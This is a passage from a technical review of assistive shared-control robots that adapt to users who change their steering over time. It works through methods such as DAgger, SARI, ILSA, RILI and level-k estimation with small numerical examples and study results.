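The recordings need goal labels, but the obvious label, the object the person ended up with, is wrong for their early inputs if the robot changed their mind. If someone wanted the cup but settled for the bowl, the robot would treat their early pushes towards the cup as clumsy attempts to reach the bowl.

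A harder problem is that people may keep changing while the robot collects its data. Javdani and colleagues retrain on the recordings from all rounds, following DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method for learning from an expert. Each new version of the assistance takes the arm to new places, and this routine ensures that the robot has data from them. But DAgger was designed for an expert who would act the same way whenever a situation recurred, and a person who is learning to rely on the robot would not.

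If a person lets go after a correct motion 10% of the time in the first round, 40% in the second and 70% from the third round on, a robot that pools equal amounts of data from each round will estimate 40% after three rounds and only 52% after five. If each round instead counts half as much as the one after it, the estimates are 53% and 66%. These are closer to the person's current behavior, but after five rounds the last two have about three-quarters of the weight, so the robot learns from much less data.

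### When the robot copies the person

In 2021, *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* introduced a robot that learns tasks from daily use instead of choosing from a list. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) added a stability analysis and more user studies. The robot uses three neural networks. The first compresses the person's inputs so far into a short code for the task. The second turns that code and the arm's position into a motion. The third detects whether the current behaviour resembles earlier recordings and sets α, the robot's share of control.

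To train the first two networks, the robot takes a snippet of an old recording, predicts the person's next input and adjusts the networks to reduce

(the person's actual next input − the predicted input)².

The robot then uses the predicted input as its own command, so it copies the person. This works while people demonstrate the whole task. Once the robot helps, a person may let go of the controls, and the recorded inputs will be zero.

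Suppose someone opens the fridge three times alone, pushing at full strength, and then three times with help, letting go halfway. Over the second half of the task, the average input in the six recordings is 0.5, which is the prediction that minimises squared error. If the networks can't distinguish the two kinds of recording, the retrained robot will pull the door at half speed during that half. If they can, the result may be worse, because the code depends on earlier inputs and the robot could learn that zeros follow zeros and stop whenever the person lets go.

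Jonnavittula and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop steering once they trust the robot and that their method doesn't account for this co-adaptation. They suggest storing an interaction only if the person corrected the robot.

In their first study, ten people reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and the robot retrained after every three trials. People spent less and less of the task steering, and for the drawer the reduction was significant after six recorded trials. One participant said that by the end they gave no assistance and the robot still moved the right way. The loss of speed in the fridge example evidently didn't stop the robot from helping in this study, but only the second retraining could use trials in which the robot had already learned something about the task.

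A second study, also with ten people, tested three kitchen tasks, such as stirring a pan with a spatula. Nine participants preferred this robot to direct teleoperation and to an earlier learning method. The study can't show whether the problem arises, because experts had recorded all the training data.

The stability analysis shows how a person's adaptation can both help and mislead such a robot. If the robot mistakes a new goal for an old one nearby, the arm's expected distance from the new goal eventually falls to at most

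α_max × (the distance between the two goals),

where α_max is the largest share of control the robot may take. In the second study this was 0.6, so with goals 10 centimetres apart the arm would end up within 6 centimetres of the new one. The proof assumes that the person pushes in proportion to the remaining distance. Someone who notices that the arm stops short can push harder. If they steer as if the goal were 15 centimetres farther on, the two commands cancel exactly at the real goal, because 0.4 × 15 equals 0.6 × 10.

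This person does better than the bound suggests. But if the robot stores the correction and copies it, it learns to keep moving at the point where the person was trying to hold it still. Storing only corrected interactions would keep out the zeros from people who rely on the robot, but not compensation like this.

### Learning from corrections without copying them

*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents ILSA, a robot that updates after every trial. It takes the positions of the arm and the objects, together with the person's input, and outputs a motion. The person usually controls only the gripper's position, while the robot controls its orientation. Tao and colleagues first trained ILSA on 50 simulated reaches per task, using a simple rule in place of the user. Along each axis, the rule pushes towards the target with a random strength between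 zero and full.

In use, the robot carries out its own motion if the direction of that motion is less than 60 degrees from the person's push. Otherwise it pauses briefly, then follows the push if the person keeps pushing the same way.

Suppose a robot lifting a cup from under a shelf hits the shelf because it has never encountered one, and the person steers it back down. A robot trained on this recording would learn to go up and then down. Tao and colleagues instead train the robot on a straight line from where its faulty motion began to where the correction ended. They also replace the person's pushes along this stretch with new ones generated by the rule from the simulated reaches, so the robot never learns an opposing push as part of the task.

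It also learns little about how this person steers. In the corrected stretches, the designer's rule serves as the user policy, so the modelled user never lets go or leaves a direction to the robot. The training objective adds another assumption by penalising the robot when it moves more along one axis but the person pushes more along another. If someone pushes straight ahead and expects the robot to supply a large sideways motion, the penalty favours moving mostly straight ahead.

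Twenty people with no experience operating robots poured cereal and put a pill bottle in a drawer, four times each. Ten used ILSA and ten used the same robot without updates. Everyone also did the tasks by direct teleoperation. With ILSA, the average time fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds for the cereal and from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds for the bottle. By the fourth trial, ILSA was significantly faster than the robot that didn't update, while the two groups' teleoperation times did not differ significantly.

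Ordinary practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But people may also have learned more from a robot that was getting better, or changed their steering to suit it, and completion times don't distinguish these effects from the robot's learning. The study supports updating the robot often, but doesn't test whether the robot can track a changing user.

### Practice over twelve days at home

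These studies leave open how long people keep changing. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) followed one person for twelve days, much longer than a laboratory session. A 39-year-old man with no measurable movement or feeling below a spinal cord injury in his neck controlled a wheeled robot with an arm in his home. He attempted wrist gestures, and fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm picked up the weak signals that still reached his muscles. A neural network classified the gestures and sent the matching command to the robot.

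After five days of trying out gestures and improving the display, Yang and colleagues kept the setup the same for a week. Each day the man used the robot to fetch a cup and drink from it. Under direct control, the time this took fell by about 33 seconds a day. The gesture classifier's accuracy showed no clear trend that week, so the improvement most likely came from the man getting better at using the robot.

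From the fourth day of that week, he could also ask the robot to line itself up with an object. With this help, the time fell by about 55 seconds a day. This faster drop doesn't show that people learn faster with help, because it comes from one person and at most four days.

He also changed how he spoke to the robot, which is a clearer sign that he adapted to its help. The robot found objects from spoken descriptions and sometimes picked the wrong one. He began to say "cup with lid" instead of "cup" and "energy drink" instead of "can", and made sure objects were within the camera's view. His goals were the same, but he had learned which inputs this system handled well. Few laboratory studies would run long enough to observe such a change over several days.

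The study also bears on how much old data a robot should keep. The researchers retrained the classifier a median of twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped or its contact with the skin had changed. Training the classifier on data from other days and then adjusting it to the current day gave mixed results, and accuracy for the right hand fell. So a robot may have to track both signals that shift within hours and skills that grow over days. If it discards old recordings at the same rate for both, it will either react too slowly to a slipped sleeve or forget what it has learned about the person.

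### Learning how strategies change

A robot that only refits its model of the user's policy always lags behind changes in the user's strategy. If it also modeled how that strategy changes, it could predict the next one. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, by Parekh and Losey, describes a robot that tries to do this using a method called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent).

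In interaction i, the person follows a strategy zᵢ, which stays the same until the interaction ends. The next strategy is

zᵢ₊₁ = f_p(zᵢ, τᵢ),

where τᵢ is everything the robot experienced during interaction i (its states, actions and rewards). The label p stands for the rule that this person currently uses to change strategy. For example, suppose a person and a robot each add a block to their own tower. A cooperative person might pick the colour the robot picked last time, a competitive one might avoid it, and a third might go through the colours in order and ignore the robot. The same person can also switch from one rule to another.

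The robot never observes the strategy or the rule. It learns to represent them in four steps.

1. An encoder compresses each interaction into ten numbers, which serve as the strategy zᵢ. A decoder uses these numbers and the robot's own path to reconstruct the rewards the robot received. Because the rewards depend on what the person did, the numbers have to capture something about the person.
2. A second encoder looks at the last four strategies and compresses them into a code for the rule p.
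3. A predictor combines this code with the latest strategy and interaction to forecast the next strategy. The robot checks the forecast by decoding it into the rewards it should expect next time.
4. The robot learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over many interactions, given the forecast and how uncertain it is.

Suppose a person is hiding on a circle, and their last four positions were 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. If they moved 30 degrees each time regardless of where the robot went, the robot can predict that they will move to 120 degrees next. The robot also has a reason to influence where people go, because it receives more reward if they move to places it can easily reach.

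Parekh and Losey tested the robot in a game of tag similar to this example. Twenty-two people clicked on a screen to choose where to hide on a circle, and a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot began with no training and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds in total. It came within half a radius of the person 37% more often than an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts by the same rule. By the last 1,000 rounds, people playing against RILI hid significantly more often in the half of the circle nearer the robot's starting point, so the robot had apparently influenced them.

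In early trials, however, people always moved to the point directly opposite the robot. To get more varied behaviour, Parekh and Losey limited each move to a quarter of the circle. Some of the variety that the robot handled well may therefore have come from this limit rather than from differences between people.

In the second study, a real robot arm and a person chose blocks for their towers. The robot first practised for 10,000 interactions with three kinds of simulated partner, like the three people described above, and then had 30 interactions with each participant. Parekh and Losey report that the robot again earned higher rewards than with the earlier method.

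In tag, people controlled only their own position, and in the tower task they chose only their own blocks. Nobody teleoperated the robot, so the studies can't show whether the method would recognise a user who pushes a joystick lightly or lets go of it. A simulation in the same paper comes closer to goal inference because a robot arm has to predict which of three objects is its partner's goal, but that partner gives no joystick input either.

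The method would be difficult to apply to an assistive arm, partly because an arm that doesn't know the user's goal receives no score during a reach. In tag, the robot receives a score that depends on its distance from the hidden person. A designer could perhaps train the decoder to reproduce joystick inputs instead of rewards, so that the strategy describes how the person steers.

The other difficulty is the amount of data. Someone who makes 50 reaches a day would need 300 days for 15,000 interactions. Practising with simulated people reduces this, but then the designer has to guess how real users change. Learning from many users would help too, and Parekh and Losey derive a guarantee for this case. If costs run from 0 to 1, then with 95% confidence the average cost with new people exceeds the average cost with N earlier people by at most

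√[(D + ln(2√N / 0.05)) / 2N].

D measures how far training has moved the robot's predictions from their starting point. Even if D were zero, 22 people would leave a margin of 0.35, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 330 people. The robot may do much better than the guarantee in practice, as it did in simulation. The guarantee also requires the new users to come from the same population as the earlier ones, which is doubtful if a laboratory trains the robot with students and then gives it to people with spinal cord injuries.

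### Light steering as a best response

The third approach needs no recordings to predict how users will change their inputs. It assumes that users want to reach the target with little effort, and calculates what they would do if they expected help.

A small example has just one dimension. The gripper is at a distance x from the target, the user adds h and the robot adds r, so the new distance is

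x′ = x + h + r.

Inputs towards the target are negative. The user chooses h to minimise x′² + h², and the robot chooses r to minimise x′² + r². Both objectives penalise ending far from the target, and each also penalises that agent's own effort.

A user who ignores the robot minimises (x + h)² + h². The derivative, 2(x + h) + 2h, is zero at h = −x/2, so this user covers half the distance. A robot that knows this covers half of what remains, r = −x/4. A user who expects that help has 3x/4 left and covers half of it, h = −3x/8. If the robot and user keep responding to each other in this way, both inputs approach −x/3.

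In the table, the starting distance is 8 and pushes towards the target are positive. The last column is for a robot that doesn't know where the target is and estimates it by assuming that users always cover half the distance.

| Help the user expects | User's push | Robot's best response | Distance the robot would infer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 5.5 |
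| 2.67 (the limit) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

In the second row, the robot places the target at 6 instead of 8, which is 25% too near. The user steers lightly because that is the better choice when the robot adds 2, not out of carelessness or fatigue. A push of 3 then gives the user a penalty of 3² + 3² = 18, while the old push of 4 would give 2² + 4² = 20.

The same model can produce a user who defers completely to the robot. The penalty on a robot's motor effort may be very small, and if it is zero, the robot closes whatever gap the user leaves. As the user comes to expect more help, their pushes shrink from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5, approaching zero. A robot that still assumes users cover half the distance would infer targets at 8, 4, 2 and 1 from these pushes.

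These users treat the robot's help as independent of their push, but the help depends on the push when the robot has to infer the target from it. If both again dislike effort equally, the robot from the last column infers a distance of 2h, expects the user to cover half of it and adds h/2 itself (counting pushes as positive again). A user who takes the latest help as given and adjusts to it each time settles at a push of 3.2. A user who understands that pushing harder brings more help minimises (8 − 1.5h)² + h² and pushes 3.69.

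This second user exaggerates a little compared with the first, because the robot is inferring the goal. Both still push less than the 4 they would give alone, so the robot places the target too near, at 6.4 and 7.4. Whether people under-steer or exaggerate may therefore depend on how well they understand where the help comes from.

### Estimating how far ahead a user reasons

Real users may not carry this reasoning to its limit. Level-k models allow for this by assigning each person a level of reasoning. People at level 0 ignore their partner, and people at each higher level respond to a partner who reasons one step less. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* uses such a model to adjust a robot's help while the person is steering.

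Before the interaction, a computer works out the best responses in turn, starting from a person who ignores the robot, and stores a policy for each step. Most machines are too complicated for simple formulas like −x/2, so the computer approximates the policies by learning the long-run cost of each state from simulated motion. The cost includes both partners' effort, which would make no difference in the one-step example because neither partner can change the other's effort by the time it acts.

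During the interaction, the robot never needs to measure the person's input. At the end of each short interval, it takes the state at the start and its own action, and simulates what would have happened under each stored human policy j. The gap between the simulated and observed motion is ρ_j. The robot adds up these gaps,

new R_j = λ × old R_j + ρ_j,

and gives policy j a probability proportional to exp(−βR_j). Policies that predict the motion well keep a small total and so become more probable. Like the retention factor for goals, a λ below 1 makes old evidence fade, so the estimate can follow a person who starts to reason differently.

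In the one-dimensional example, suppose the robot adds 2 and the distance falls from 8 to 3.1. The first three user policies in the table predict distances of 2, 3 and 3.25, which differ from the observed distance by 1.1, 0.1 and 0.15. With β = 2, the policies' probabilities are 0.07, 0.49 and 0.44. The second and third policies are almost equally likely, but this hardly matters because the robot's best responses to them are almost the same.

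To choose its next action, the robot minimises its expected cost over all the policies. If the long-run cost is quadratic and the robot approximates the motion over each interval as a straight step, the answer has a closed form. In the example it is

r = −(x + h̄)/2,

where h̄ is the average of the predicted human inputs, weighted by their probabilities. At a distance of 3.1, the average predicted push is 1.15, so the robot adds 0.98. It doesn't have to search for the best action at every interval, although it still has to simulate each policy to compute the gaps.

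The researchers tested the method only in simulation, on a standard control problem and a robot arm moving in a plane. The robot's estimate moved closer to the simulated person's actual mix of levels. The robot also had a lower total cost than one that responded to the most probable level and one that averaged its stored responses. This shows that the method can recognise behaviour it has policies for. If a person does something else, such as exploring, the probabilities still add up to one and the robot treats the person as a mixture of levels. The simulations don't show whether people who steer real arms reason in this way.

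The robot in these simulations also knew the target, so it only had to infer how the person reasoned. If it knew neither the target nor the person's reasoning, a single push would be ambiguous. A push of 3 could come from a user who ignores the robot and wants a target 6 away, or from one who expects help and wants a target 8 away.

A robot can work out both the target and how the user steers from two pushes made at different positions, as long as the user steers the same way both times. Say the user expects help and pushes 3 at position 0, then 1.125 once the gripper has reached position 5. The push fell by 1.875 over 5 units, or 0.375 per unit, so each push covers three-eighths of the remaining distance and the target is at 3/0.375 = 8. If the user had ignored the robot at first and pushed 4, then started counting on its help before the second push, the same calculation would put the target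 at about 7.
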